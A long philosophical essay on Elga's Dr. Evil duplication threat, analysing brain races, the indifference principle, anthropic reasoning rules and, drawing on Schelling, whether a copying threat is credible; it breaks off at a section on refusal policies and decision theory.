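Elga imagines the PDF responding to hundreds of brains by making thousands, and Dr. Evil responding to those thousands by making millions. The table shows a selfish recipient at each stage of such a race, with t = d = 100 and c = 40.

| Latest move | N | M | Nt | c + Md | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
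| The PDF makes Dup | 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 | Surrenders |
| Dr. Evil installs 300 brains | 1 | 300 | 100 | 30,040 | Refuses |
| The PDF makes 3,000 copies | 3,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 30,040 | Surrenders |
| Dr. Evil installs 2 million brains | 3,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 200,000,040 | Refuses |
| The PDF makes one copy more than that | 2,000,001 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,100 | 200,000,040 | Surrenders |

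When the two punishments are equally bad, the recipient should surrender if N − M is greater than c/t, so the outcome depends on the difference between N and M rather than their ratio. If c is 40, the PDF needs a lead of one copy, whether Dr. Evil has made two million brains or none. Against a fanatic for whom c is 5,000, it needs a lead of 51.

Whoever is reading the letter fares badly when the two sides have similar numbers of copies. If each side has two million, he is almost certainly not the original. Whether he surrenders or refuses, he has about an even chance of torture and an expected loss of just under 50, with refusing better by only about 0.00001. When Dup was the only copy, surrendering carried an expected loss of 20.

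Harsher punishment can take the place of more copies, because only the product Md matters. Dr. Evil could match 3,000 threatened copies at t = 100 by installing 3,000 brains at d = 100, 300 at d = 1,000, or 30 at d = 10,000. The PDF can likewise make fewer copies by raising t. If there is a limit to how bad a punishment can be, and both sides reach it, the outcome again depends on the number of copies.

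### What the defence needs

The brains must also seem to read the letter. Otherwise, anyone who sees it can rule out being a defensive copy, and M drops out of the calculation. Dr. Evil therefore needs equipment that gives every brain his experiences as he has them, including ones he didn't foresee.

The brains don't have to read it at the same time he does. Elga's definition allows similar predicaments to occur at different times, and *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) applies this to a version of the story in which Dr. Evil and his replica live at different times. On this account, Dr. Evil should start to doubt the date, and the gap in time should not reduce his doubts about being on the moon.

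It follows that N and M should count readings of the letter, not brains. If Dr. Evil shows 300 brains the letter a hundred times each and erases their memories between readings, he has 30,000 defensive readings without building another vat. The PDF could do the same with Dup.

The threatened copies must also remember Dr. Evil installing the brains, since otherwise their situation would differ from his. The PDF would gain nothing by making Dup from an older record of Dr. Evil that lacks this memory. Dup might then surrender, but anyone who remembered installing the brains would know that he wasn't Dup and could ignore the threat.

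But giving Dup the memory helps the PDF. If it can question Dup, or read his memories directly, it can find out how many brains Dr. Evil has and make more copies before it sends the letter. Dr. Evil could prevent this only by not knowing the number himself, for instance by letting a machine choose it at random.

Finally, the recipient must believe that Dr. Evil will punish a brain that surrenders. Even if Dr. Evil had a reason to do so, it would be difficult in practice. The brains are in the same state as he is, so they will surrender only if he does. He would therefore have to punish them just after handing his battlestation over to the PDF, which could rescue them. An automatic device might act first, but if the recipient thinks it has only a 50% chance of working, he should count a punishment of 100 as 50. Dr. Evil would then need about twice as many brains.

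### Remembering the brains

An anonymous referee gave Elga an objection to this defence. Dr. Evil believes there are many brains because he remembers creating them. If he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who created them, and therefore not one of them.

Elga replies that Dr. Evil should trust this memory only in part, as he did when he read the PDF's letter. He has good reason to believe that Dr. Evil built and filled the vats, but not that he himself is Dr. Evil, because every brain in the vats has the same memory.

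The reply works only if the vats provide accurate records. Suppose the recipient remembers closing the door of the vat room and walking away. If he is a brain, he never walked anywhere, and the vat gave him that memory. He can still learn from it what Dr. Evil did, provided the vat only passes on what happens to Dr. Evil.

If Dr. Evil also rehearsed by sending forged letters to the brains in the vats, a recipient would have to consider that the PDF might never have written to anyone. This would help Dr. Evil by giving the recipient a reason to doubt that any threatened copies existed. But it would weaken Elga's reply, because the recipient could no longer treat his experiences as a reliable record of Dr. Evil's life. He might even wonder whether his memory of building the vats was part of a rehearsal.

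### Rewards for refusing

A gentler version of the defence has come up in online discussion of a similar threat. The person under threat commits to making a vast number of copies later, when he has far greater resources. Each copy will go through exactly what he is going through now, and each one that refuses will get a long and blissful life.

The recipient should surrender only if Nt is greater than c + Mr, where r is the value of the reward. Missing a reward of 100 is as bad as suffering a punishment of 100, so the calculation is the same as before. But it may be hard to offer anyone a reward as good as torture is bad. If r is only 20 and t is 100, it takes about 15,000 rewarded copies to offset 3,000 threatened ones. The defence's proposer admitted that it fails for anyone who thinks torture is vastly worse than bliss is good.

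Rewards also take more resources to provide than punishments. If everyone in the same state chooses alike, a successful defence by punishment never requires Dr. Evil to hurt a brain, whereas a successful defence by reward requires him to reward every copy he promised to make. But he will still control his battlestation when the rewards are due.

Making the copies later causes a further problem, because they will exist only if the original refuses. A recipient who expects everyone in his state to refuse should believe that there will be many rewarded copies and that he is probably one of them, so he has reason to refuse. If he expects everyone to surrender, he should believe that the rewarded copies will never be made. He must then be either the original or a threatened copy, so he still has reason to surrender. Each expectation gives him reason to do what he expects, so the promise can't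 persuade someone who starts out expecting to surrender. Brains that Dr. Evil has already installed avoid this problem because they exist whatever he decides.

*Back to the Future* proposes a related use of copies to relieve suffering, including past suffering. Someone would make many copies of a sufferer's next moment, except that in the copies the pain stops. The sufferer then becomes uncertain which of these comes next for her. Dr. Evil could use this to make the PDF's threat less frightening. If he arranged nine such copies for every man the PDF tortured, a man who refused might expect only a one-in-ten chance that his torture would continue. A threat of 100 would then count for little more than 10, and he would refuse at c = 40.

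This proposal assumes that a copy is the sufferer just as much as the original is. Someone who rejects that assumption will say that the tortured man suffers exactly as long as he would have anyway, and that Dr. Evil has merely created nine other people who feel relieved. Elga's argument requires only that the recipient can't tell which person he already is, so it doesn't depend on such a strong assumption about personal identity.

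### Whether the race refutes Indifference

Elga still concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender to the original threat, but he is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. He dislikes the thought that "the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of brain race" (he credits the term "brain race" to Stephanie Lewis). He doesn't say whether his discomfort is a reason to give up Indifference.

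Anyone who agrees that a single duplicate in a distant laboratory can give Dr. Evil a reason to surrender has already accepted what is strange about the race, because the later rounds only repeat it with larger numbers. Someone might still treat the race as a *reductio*, meaning that it discredits Indifference by deriving something absurd from it, because the vats in the basement don't affect the bomb or what happens to the man on the moon if he surrenders. But Dup doesn't affect these things either.

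People can also manipulate ordinary beliefs by manufacturing things. Suppose a forger floods a town with counterfeit coins that nobody can tell from real ones. A merchant may now reasonably refuse a good coin, and the mint could restore her confidence by issuing many more real ones. The town's trade would then depend on whether the forger or the mint made more coins. That would be bad for the town, but it is no objection to estimating the chance of a fake from the proportion of fakes. So it is not absurd in itself that two sides can push a rational person's credence back and forth by making more of something.

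Adlam's argument shows a limit of the comparison. Some process brought the merchant this coin out of all the coins in the town, and she can reason about how likely that process was to bring her a fake. According to Adlam, no process selected the recipient from among the people reading the letter. Someone who thinks this difference matters will find the brain race more suspicious than the coin race, but that is because they already doubted that the recipient should divide his credence equally.

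The race also arises without Indifference, for an original who is certain that he is the original, knows that all the copies will choose as he does, and minds the torture of any copy as much as his own. If he treats his choice as evidence of theirs, he expects a total loss of Nt if everyone refuses and c + Md if everyone surrenders. He should surrender only if Nt is greater than c + Md, which is exactly the selfish recipient's rule. In his case, the rule describes a familiar kind of conflict, horrible but not paradoxical, in which each side holds hostages and the side that threatens more suffering gets its way.

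The race therefore seems to be an odd consequence of Indifference, not a refutation of it. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo treat equal credence as only a sensible default, which they would abandon if there were a reason to think one identity more likely than another. That does not avoid the race, because the unpleasantness of a brain race is not evidence about who anyone is.

### Who wins, and what could stop the race

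In Elga's story, the PDF has an advantage because it sends the letter. Dr. Evil must prepare his brains beforehand, so the PDF can wait until it knows how many there are. Dr. Evil has the smaller advantage of winning ties, because c is on his side of the comparison. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which side has the resources for more copies or worse punishments. Moving last is a less secure advantage than it looks, because copies made after the letter can also count. For example, Dr. Evil might have a reliable machine that will build more brains next year whatever he decides, and the PDF might have one too.

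Either side could avoid making many copies by finding a sign that distinguishes the copies from the original. Adlam describes two copies of a woman, one with her hair dyed blue and the other green, who wake up without having seen their hair. If they feel exactly the same, they can't tell from their experience which copy they are. But if one of the dyes stings, the copy with sore eyes faces an ordinary factual question, which dye stings, and can look for evidence to answer it. Similarly, if copying were known to cause headaches, a recipient without a headache would have good reason to think he was the original.

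Dr. Evil needs a sign that the PDF can't reproduce and that he can check for himself. A password would not work, because any copy made after he chose it would remember it. But he might, for example, pick a very large number after reading the letter, have the battlestation's computer factor it, and multiply the factors to check the result. If the PDF could neither observe his answer nor factor Dup's number in time, it could not show Dup a correct result. A recipient who had checked one could then be confident that he wasn't in the lab, so he would need no brains to protect him. However, Elga stipulates that Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, which rules out any such sign.

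If Dr. Evil's vats reproduced sights and sounds but not smells, the PDF could counter the defensive brains by writing its letter on scented paper and putting the same scent in Dup's room. Anyone who smelled it would know that he wasn't in a vat, so even millions of brains would be useless and one threatened copy might be enough.

Weatherson points out that Dr. Evil has a much easier way out if we read Indifference narrowly, as applying only to completely specific predicaments. These settle every fact about the world, including facts unrelated to the threat. Suppose someone tells Dr. Evil that scientists have discovered a new element but not what its half-life is. The possible values form a continuous range, and he gives each exact value a credence of 0. Every completely specific predicament includes one of those values, so it also gets a credence of 0. All the predicaments therefore have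 equal credence, and Dr. Evil obeys Indifference even if he is certain that he is on the moon.

Weatherson takes this to be a fault in the wording. It would be strange if someone could be 90% confident of one identity without knowing the half-life, but had to drop to 50% on learning that it was 1.415 nanoseconds. He first considers requiring equal credence *conditional* on either of two similar predicaments being one's own. This isn't enough, because it fixes what the recipient should think given each exact half-life but not overall. Weatherson therefore suggests applying the principle to broader descriptions, such as "the original" and "the copy". These deserve equal credence if no world contains more than one of either, every world that contains one contains the other, and the two always have indistinguishable experiences. This closes the loophole, so the race can continue.

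If only one side had infinitely many copies, it would win the race, since the recipient's credence that he was one of the other side's copies would be 0. If both did, neither would win, because Nt and c + Md would both be infinite and neither would be greater. The share of copies that are threatened would not settle it either, because that share seems to depend on the order in which the copies are listed. If you alternate threatened and defensive copies, half seem to be threatened. If you list two defensive copies after each threatened one, only a third seem to be, although both lists eventually include every copy.

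Imprecise credence could remove the incentive for each side to make more copies, but not the incentive to threaten worse punishments. Suppose the recipient's credence in each possible identity ranges from 0 to 1, and he follows the cautious rule, which compares only the worst expected results. The worst expected loss is t if he refuses, and the larger of c and d if he surrenders, however many copies there are. With t = 100 and c = 40, Dr. Evil needs only one brain, with a punishment slightly worse than 100. The PDF can't counter this by making a million copies, but it can by threatening Dup with an even worse punishment. With a narrower range of credences, the number of copies would start to matter again.

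The recipient could ignore the race altogether if Adlam is right that his credences only express how much he cares about each copy. She permits any non-negative weights, including zero, and gives the example of *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance from the random motion of particles and mostly last only a moment. You might reasonably leave them out when deciding how to bet, since they won't survive to enjoy their winnings. A recipient who gave every copy a weight of zero would refuse to surrender, however many copies either side made. But a copy the PDF is about to torture will last long enough to suffer for his choice, so the reason for ignoring Boltzmann brains doesn't apply to him.

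## Whether the power to make copies makes the threat credible

Without Elga's guarantee that the PDF never misleads anyone, Dr. Evil must ask whether anyone has copied him and, if so, whether the PDF would torture a copy for refusing. The power to make copies helps answer both questions, but it helps much more with the first.

### Credence that the copies exist

Suppose the recipient considers only two possibilities. Either the PDF has made N copies, as its letter claims, or it is bluffing and Dr. Evil is the only reader. Let p be the probability he assigns to the N copies existing, based on general evidence such as the state of copying technology, before he takes into account that he is reading the letter. If the copies exist, indifference requires him to divide his credence equally among the N + 1 readers. But indifference applies only to predicaments within one world, so he needs another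 rule to weigh being a copy in one world against being the original in another.

The two main candidates are the *self-sampling assumption* and the *self-indication assumption*. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the self-sampling assumption as the rule that you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in a suitable group, the *reference class*. The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. To apply it, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your position that it implies.

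The two rules give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails). If each waking counts as a separate observer and the reference class contains only wakings in the experiment, then under self-sampling, being awake is no evidence about the coin, since everyone in the class is awake however it landed. Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2. Self-indication gives tails twice the weight of heads because tails produces two observers, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3, which is also Elga's answer. Neal says the problem arguably supports self-indication.

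The same reasoning applies to the letter. Under self-sampling, if the reference class contains only the letter's readers, the recipient's credence that the copies exist stays at p, so his credence that he is a copy is pN/(N + 1). Under self-indication, the copies hypothesis has weight p(N + 1), because it has N + 1 readers, and the bluff has weight 1 − p. His credence that he is a copy is therefore pN/[p(N + 1) + 1 − p] = pN/(1 + pN). The table shows both results when p is 0.001.

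| Copies claimed (N) | Credence in being a copy: self-sampling, readers only | Credence in being a copy: self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Under self-sampling, his credence that he is a copy cannot exceed p, however many copies the sender claims. With t = 100 and c = 40, a selfish recipient needs a credence of about 0.29 to have reason to surrender. Here p is lower than that, so he should ignore the letter. Under self-indication, he should surrender if pNt is greater than c, which here takes just over 400 copies.

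Both rules have awkward consequences. Suppose the PDF sends Dr. Evil its letter today and will toss a fair coin tomorrow. If the coin lands tails, the PDF will make nine copies of him as he was just before he opened the letter, and let them read it too. Under self-sampling, a recipient who doesn't know who he is has a credence of 0.5 that the coin lands heads and he is the original, and 0.05 that it lands tails and he is the original. If he then learns that he is the original, his credence in heads should rise to 10/11, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

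The *doomsday argument* uses the same pattern of reasoning to infer from our early place in human history that there will probably not be vastly many people after us. According to *Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks proposed the rule in 1992 to rebut that argument. The rule also removes the oddity about the coin, because the extra weight it gives to tails exactly cancels the effect of finding out that one is the original. The recipient's credence in heads is therefore 1/2, as it should be.

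Self-indication favours hypotheses merely because they imply more observers, and a bluffing threatener would exploit this. Ken Olum has defended the rule, and Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic have criticised his defence.

Self-sampling protects the recipient only if he keeps the reference class small. Suppose he adds eight billion people who never received a letter. A random member of this larger class is about a million times as likely to be reading the letter if there are a million copies as if there are none. His reading the letter is therefore strong evidence that the copies exist, and his credence that he is one of them is again about 0.999. The self-sampling assumption does not determine which class is right.

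The choice of rule also matters less if such threats are common. Suppose a thousand threateners each claim to have made a million copies of their victims, and only one is telling the truth. A thousand originals and a million copies read their letters, so about 99.9% of the readers are copies. Someone who knows these figures and counts all the readers in his reference class has a credence of about 0.999 that he is a copy under either rule. If there is only ever one threat, there is no such population to count, and the rules can disagree.

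A third approach, which gives Neal's paper its title, uses only *non-indexical* evidence, meaning evidence that can be stated without words like "I" or "now". The recipient asks how likely it was that *somebody* would have exactly these memories and sensations. If the copies are exact, the answer is the same whether or not they exist, because Dr. Evil would be in this state anyway. His credence that they exist therefore stays at p. But if each copy has a few stray sensations of its own, a million copies give this precise combination about a million more chances to occur, and the result is close to self-indication. To convince someone who reasons this way, a threatener would do better to make slightly varied copies than the perfect ones in Elga's story.

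### Whether a larger number is more frightening

The figures above keep p at 0.001 while N grows, which assumes that a claim to have made a million copies is as believable as a claim to have made one. A similar problem arises in *Pascal's mugging*, where a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use secret powers to hurt an enormous number of people if you refuse. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a larger number. If your credence falls more slowly than his number grows, the expected harm from refusing eventually outweighs the value of your wallet.

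Under self-indication, the recipient's credence that he is a copy depends on the expected number of copies, E, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their prior probabilities. His credence is E/(1 + E), which reduces to the earlier formula when the only possibilities are N copies and none. If p falls in proportion to 1/N, then pN stays constant and a larger claim doesn't change his credence. If p falls faster, larger claims lower his credence. If p falls more slowly, a large enough claim makes him nearly certain that he is a copy.

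The recipient has good reasons to lower p as the claimed number of copies rises. The PDF can write a larger number in its letter just as easily, but it may need about a thousand times as much equipment to make a thousand times as many copies. Bluffers also have more reason to claim large numbers if they know that large numbers work. Suppose the recipient thinks that one in a hundred letters claiming a thousand copies is true, that one in a million letters claiming a million copies is true, and that no copies exist when a letter is false. The expected number of copies is then 10 for the smaller claim and 1 for the larger, so his credence that he is a copy is about 0.91 for the smaller claim and 0.5 for the larger.

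However, p may not fall this fast, because most of the difficulty may lie in making the first copy. If the copies are computer programs, someone who can run a thousand may well be able to run ten thousand, so multiplying the claimed number by ten shouldn't divide the claim's probability by ten. Limits on energy and equipment would eventually lower p, but perhaps only after pN had become large.

One proposed answer to the ordinary mugging does not help here. It says that very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so your credence that you are such a person should be at most about 1/N. This would cancel the effect of the mugger raising N. But each copy who receives the PDF's letter decides only whether *he* will be tortured, and if the copies exist, nearly everyone who reads the letter is in that position.

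The copying threat is also more limited than the mugging. The mugger can keep raising the threatened harm, but a selfish recipient of the copying threat never loses more than t by refusing, however many copies there are. Adding copies pressures him by making it less likely that he is the original, and so less likely that he will lose anything by surrendering.

### Whether a possible copy can trust his evidence

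The recipient's estimate of p depends on what he remembers about copying technology. If he may be a copy, somebody may have tampered with those memories. Bostrom's *simulation argument* faces a similar difficulty. Bostrom argues that advanced civilisations would have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people like their ancestors. He concludes that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, unless almost no civilisations become that advanced or almost no advanced civilisations want to run such simulations. He adds that if a fraction *x* of people with such experiences are simulated, you should have credence *x* that you are one of them.

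Bostrom supports this last step with an analogy. If 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012) points out that this is reasonable only if you have no other evidence about whether you carry it. Bostrom therefore has to assume that we have good evidence about the limits of computing but no good evidence that we have real human hands. Birch finds this hard to justify, because if we can't rely on our experience as evidence that we have hands, it is unclear why we should rely on it as evidence of how powerful a computer could be.

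A simulated person could safely infer only that somebody was able to run at least one simulation. One might object that he can also study the computers around him, since the machine running the simulation must be as powerful as they are. Birch replies that nobody needs to build a powerful computer to make one person believe he has seen one.

Elga's original case is an exception, as Birch recognises, because the recipient can doubt who he is without doubting what he remembers about the world. This requires the duplicate's experiences to match his completely. If you knew that a brain in a vat had all your experiences except that bananas looked a different colour to it, and you didn't know whether you were that brain, you would have to doubt what colour bananas are.

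A recipient who no longer assumes that the PDF is honest might suspect it of giving its copies false memories of news about copying. This suspicion gives him little reason to doubt that copying is possible. If he is the original, the news he remembers is genuine, and copying is possible. If he is a copy, the news may be false, but somebody has evidently made him. The suspicion does undermine his estimate of how many copies there are, because if he is a copy, his existence shows only that there is at least one.

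Birch considers the same kind of reply on Bostrom's behalf and rejects it. He imagines someone who hears that 60% of people carry the DNA, and also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If this person has no reason to think he is a non-carrier, he has no reason to believe the figure. If he does have such a reason, he has evidence about himself and shouldn't simply adopt the figure as his credence that he is a carrier. A critic can answer that if the figure is true, the person's credence should be 60%, and if it is false, he is certainly a carrier, so overall his credence can't be below 60%. This is correct if 60% is the right credence when the figure is true. Birch can deny that it is, because learning that the figure is true would itself give the person some evidence that he is a non-carrier.

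The recipient has more reason to trust his memories than someone worried about living in a simulation. Birch sees no reason to think that simulators would tell their creations the truth about physics. But a threatener who wants to influence Dr. Evil has a reason to leave the copies' memories alone, because the threat works only if those memories match Dr. Evil's. A false memory of copying technology would therefore work against the purpose of the letter, though this doesn't prove that the recipient's memories are accurate.

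### Why torture a copy who has refused?

Even if the recipient is sure that the copies exist, he has to judge whether the PDF would torture one. The table sets out the possible courses of events as a simple game. The original's surrender adds 1,000 to the PDF's payoff, and torturing a copy subtracts 1 for time, equipment and remorse.

| Reader | His choice | The PDF's next move | Result for him | Result for the PDF |
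|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Surrenders | None needed | −40 | 1,000 |
| Original | Refuses | None possible | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | Surrenders | Treats him well | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | Refuses | Tortures him | −100 | −1 |
| Copy | Refuses | Spares him | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with its last move. Once a copy has refused, the PDF does better by sparing him. Torturing him would lower its payoff by 1 and gain it nothing, because the ten minutes are over and the original has already made his choice. A copy who foresees this can safely refuse, and so can the original. The threat therefore fails if everyone knows that the PDF considers only what it can still gain.

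Readers surrender only because they expect the PDF to torture anyone who refuses, which it would not want to do when the time came. This weakness is easy to miss if one ignores the order of the moves. According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), John von Neumann defined games as sequences of moves in 1928, then reduced them to a single stage in which each player chooses a whole strategy at once. In this reduced form, it looks reasonable for the PDF to plan to torture anyone who refuses and for every reader to surrender. Neither side could do better by changing its plan alone, because the PDF never has to torture anybody if every reader surrenders.

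Copying helps the PDF in other ways. The PDF could never threaten Dr. Evil directly, but it can now threaten someone who may be reading the letter in his place. Hostages also become easier to obtain and to hide. Nobody will search for a duplicate they don't know exists, and someone with a complete record of Dr. Evil can make another duplicate whenever he likes, whereas a kidnapper has to capture each victim.

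None of this gives the PDF a reason to torture a copy who refuses. In one respect, its motive is weaker than that of an ordinary extortionist, who can be angry that his victim has denied him something. A copy's refusal deprives the PDF of nothing, and the PDF cares about the copy's choice only as a sign of what the original has done.

Making more copies can compensate for a threat that the PDF will probably not carry out. Suppose that *N* copies certainly exist and that the PDF will torture those who refuse with probability *e*. If *t* is the loss from torture and *c* is the loss from surrendering, a selfish recipient who accepts Indifference should surrender if *N* × *e* × *t* is greater than *c*. At *t* = 100 and *c* = 40, one copy is enough if *e* is 1, but the PDF needs 41 copies if *e* is 0.01. Adding copies does not always work on an evidential theorist who wants the plan to succeed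 whoever he is. If *e* is 0.3, his expected loss from refusing stays below 30 however many copies there are, so he refuses rather than lose 40 by surrendering.

However, the PDF has to be willing to torture many copies, not just make them. Suppose it makes a thousand but would be willing to torture only 30 of those who refuse, chosen at random. A fanatic for whom c is 5,000 then has an expected loss of about 3 if he refuses and about 5 if he surrenders, so he refuses. The other 970 copies lower both figures in the same proportion, as Dr. Evil's harmless brains did, so they don't affect his choice. The PDF would have to be willing to torture at least 51 copies to change his mind.

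Threats against very large numbers of copies are less credible. Everyone in the same state chooses alike, so if one reader of the message refuses, they all do, and the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) must torture every copy to carry out its threat. If torturing one copy is a loss of 1 to the PDF, torturing a million is a loss of a million, which is far more than it would gain from Dr. Evil's surrender. So even if the PDF can easily make copies, it may not be willing to torture them all.

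### What could make the PDF carry out its threat

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own freedom. He advised anyone who wants others to believe something false about his intentions to "make it true". In one of his examples, a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller won't be convinced if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller can see that he has made this bet, she has to sell at his price or not at all.

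The PDF could try to do the same with a machine that automatically tortures any copy who fails to surrender within ten minutes. This would favour the PDF, because it would have made its last choice before the recipient made his. But the machine has to be hard to switch off. Schelling notes that the seller could get round the buyer's bet by paying the other party to the bet to release the buyer. Similarly, if an engineer can stop the machine, the PDF will want him to do so as soon as everyone has refused.

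Such a device is also risky when the two sides communicate by letter. Schelling describes two people who each bind themselves to an offer by signing it, without knowing whether the other has already signed an incompatible one. If Dr. Evil has irreversibly locked his controls before he reads the PDF's letter, he can't surrender. The machine will then torture copies who could not have prevented it, and the PDF will get nothing in return.

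The PDF might instead want to protect its reputation. Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone may gain little from resisting a minor attack, but can point to the value of being believed next time. An organisation that often deals with villains has more to gain from such a reputation than one that expects to write a single letter. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can because it has future accidents to think about.

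But Schelling says that relying on reputation works only if people can observe both the original commitment and the outcome. Dup is in a sealed laboratory, and if nobody outside will ever know whether the PDF tortured him, sparing him can't damage its reputation. The PDF could release a recording, but an organisation that can give Dup a convincing imitation of the moon could also fake a recording of his torture. Faking it and sparing him would be easier than torturing him, and future villains would know that.

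A reputation for honesty works better because it covers everything the PDF says. Schelling imagines a society in which some people regard the words "cross my heart" as binding. These people have an advantage in bargaining if others know who they are, since their final offers really are final. Elga's PDF has the same advantage if its honesty covers declared intentions, since it would then have to carry out the torture even if nobody would find out. But an organisation that would torture a helpless man to avoid having misled him would have an unusual combination of scruples.

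A threatener who enjoys torture has a motive to hurt a copy who refuses, even without witnesses. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 "is more likely to get the $10 if his eyes are bloodshot". But a cruel threatener may torture the copies whether or not they refuse, in which case they gain nothing by surrendering.

The recipient should therefore compare the probability of torture if he is a copy and refuses with the probability if he is a copy and surrenders. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as a threat. The table gives illustrative figures, again with t = 100 and c = 40, for a selfish recipient who is sure that the copies exist.

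| Threatener | Chance of torture after refusing | Chance of torture after surrendering | Effective threat | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely honest | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Vindictive but careless | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | 1 |
| Sadistic | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Probably bluffing | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

On these figures, the sadist is only slightly more effective than the probable bluffer, although he is far more likely to torture someone. The ideal threatener would be angry at anyone who refused and would always keep his word to anyone who gave in.

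That reliability creates a problem for the PDF, because its letter both threatens Dup and promises to treat him well if he surrenders. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that a promise, unlike a threat, has to be carried out when it succeeds. If a million copies surrender, the PDF will have a million people to look after when it no longer needs anything from them. A recipient who expects it to delete them instead has less reason to surrender, unless he thinks deletion is much better than torture.

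### Proof that every reader can see

The PDF could try to remove the recipient's doubts by showing him proof. Schelling remarks that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, because a person telling the truth can call on a reputable doctor or auditor to confirm it. But whatever the PDF shows Dr. Evil, it must also show his copies. If only the original receives a film of the laboratory, anyone who watches it can infer that he is the original and ignore the threat.

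This rules out the most natural demonstration, in which the PDF shows its power over the recipient's surroundings, for example by announcing that the walls of the battlestation are about to turn green. The walls would turn green in the laboratory, so Dup would learn that he was a copy, but they would stay grey on the moon, so Dr. Evil would learn that he was safe. The test would prove to a copy that the PDF controls his world, but it would also free Dr. Evil from the threat, and he is the only person whose surrender the PDF wants.

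A demonstration that involves somebody else avoids this difficulty. Suppose the PDF connects every reader by video to an earlier copy of Dr. Evil and lets the reader ask the copy about a childhood secret that Dr. Evil has never told anyone. The readers are all in the same state, so they will all ask the same question and hear the same answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the PDF has access to Dr. Evil's memories. It is weaker evidence that the PDF can make a conscious copy of him, since it might only be able to read his memories. It is no evidence of how many copies are reading the letter now.

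An independent inspector could provide better evidence of how many copies exist. Suppose she visits the laboratory, counts the copies and signs a certificate that nobody could forge on the moon, though the PDF could fake the equipment for checking it in the laboratory. If the recipient is on the moon, the certificate is genuine and the copies exist. If he isn't, he must be a copy himself. Either way, he can be sure that the PDF has made at least one copy. If he also thinks that the PDF would create copies only to match what the original sees, he can trust the number on the certificate, because a copy would receive a fake only if the original had received a genuine one with the same number.

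She could also certify that an automatic torture machine was in place, and the same reasoning would apply. She would find it much harder to certify what the PDF will decide to do later. An inspection can show that the PDF has a room full of prisoners and the means to hurt them, but if the PDF can still choose whether to do so, the recipient has to judge its motives for himself.

The PDF could show that it is willing to torture the copies by doing so when the readers refuse, and then sending a second letter. But the tortured copies would remember the torture, so anyone who remembers refusing the first letter and coming to no harm could rule out being one of them. To threaten Dr. Evil again, the PDF would have to make new copies that share his memory of refusing and being left alone, which would require an up-to-date record of him. If it had spared the first copies, they would still match him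 and it could use them again. The PDF would therefore lose its existing hostages by carrying out the threat, which gives it another reason not to.

Being left unharmed is also evidence for the recipient. Suppose he is sure that there are nine copies and thinks the PDF is equally likely to be serious or bluffing. He refuses, the ten minutes pass, and nothing happens. If the PDF was serious, only one of the ten readers, the original, would be unharmed. If it was bluffing, all ten would be. His credence that it was bluffing should therefore rise from 1/2 to 10/11. His credence that he is the original should rise only from 0.1 to about 0.18, because if the PDF was bluffing, he may well be a copy it decided not to hurt.

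## Refusal as a policy and the confined AI

Before any letter arrives, Dr. Evil wants everyone who might read one to refuse. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, and if all the readers refuse, he keeps his battlestation and loses nothing. Once he is reading the letter, he fears that he is Dup, and so does every other reader. With one copy, t = 100 and c = 40, each of them has reason to surrender. If the PDF announces its letter a day ahead, Dr. Evil can work out in advance that he will want to surrender when he reads it, even though he still wants every reader to refuse.

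People who expect to change their minds usually expect to learn something or to give in to temptation, but Dr. Evil expects neither. He wants the same thing throughout: that *he* should escape torture and keep his plans. In the evening, "he" can only mean the man on the moon, but in the morning the person reading the message doesn't know whether "he" means that man or Dup. A vow to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because Dup will remember making the vow, although he never made it, and keeping it would send him to the torture chamber to protect another man's battlestation.

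Dr. Evil could lock his controls so that he can't surrender, and make sure the PDF knows this before it sends its letter. Without a lock, he needs a reason to refuse that still persuades him after he has read the letter.

### Deciding as if in advance

Some decision theorists think there is such a reason. According to *updateless decision theory*, you should work out which policy was best given your beliefs before the message came, and follow it even if another act now looks better. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats your choice as the output of a procedure. You ask what would happen if the procedure gave a particular answer wherever anyone runs it or predicts it.

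According to the encyclopedia entry *acausal trade*, causal decision theorists treat the procedure that produces an agent's choices as if nothing had caused it, while updateless theorists treat it as both a cause and an effect. If the PDF has studied how Dr. Evil decides, his way of deciding helped cause the letter.

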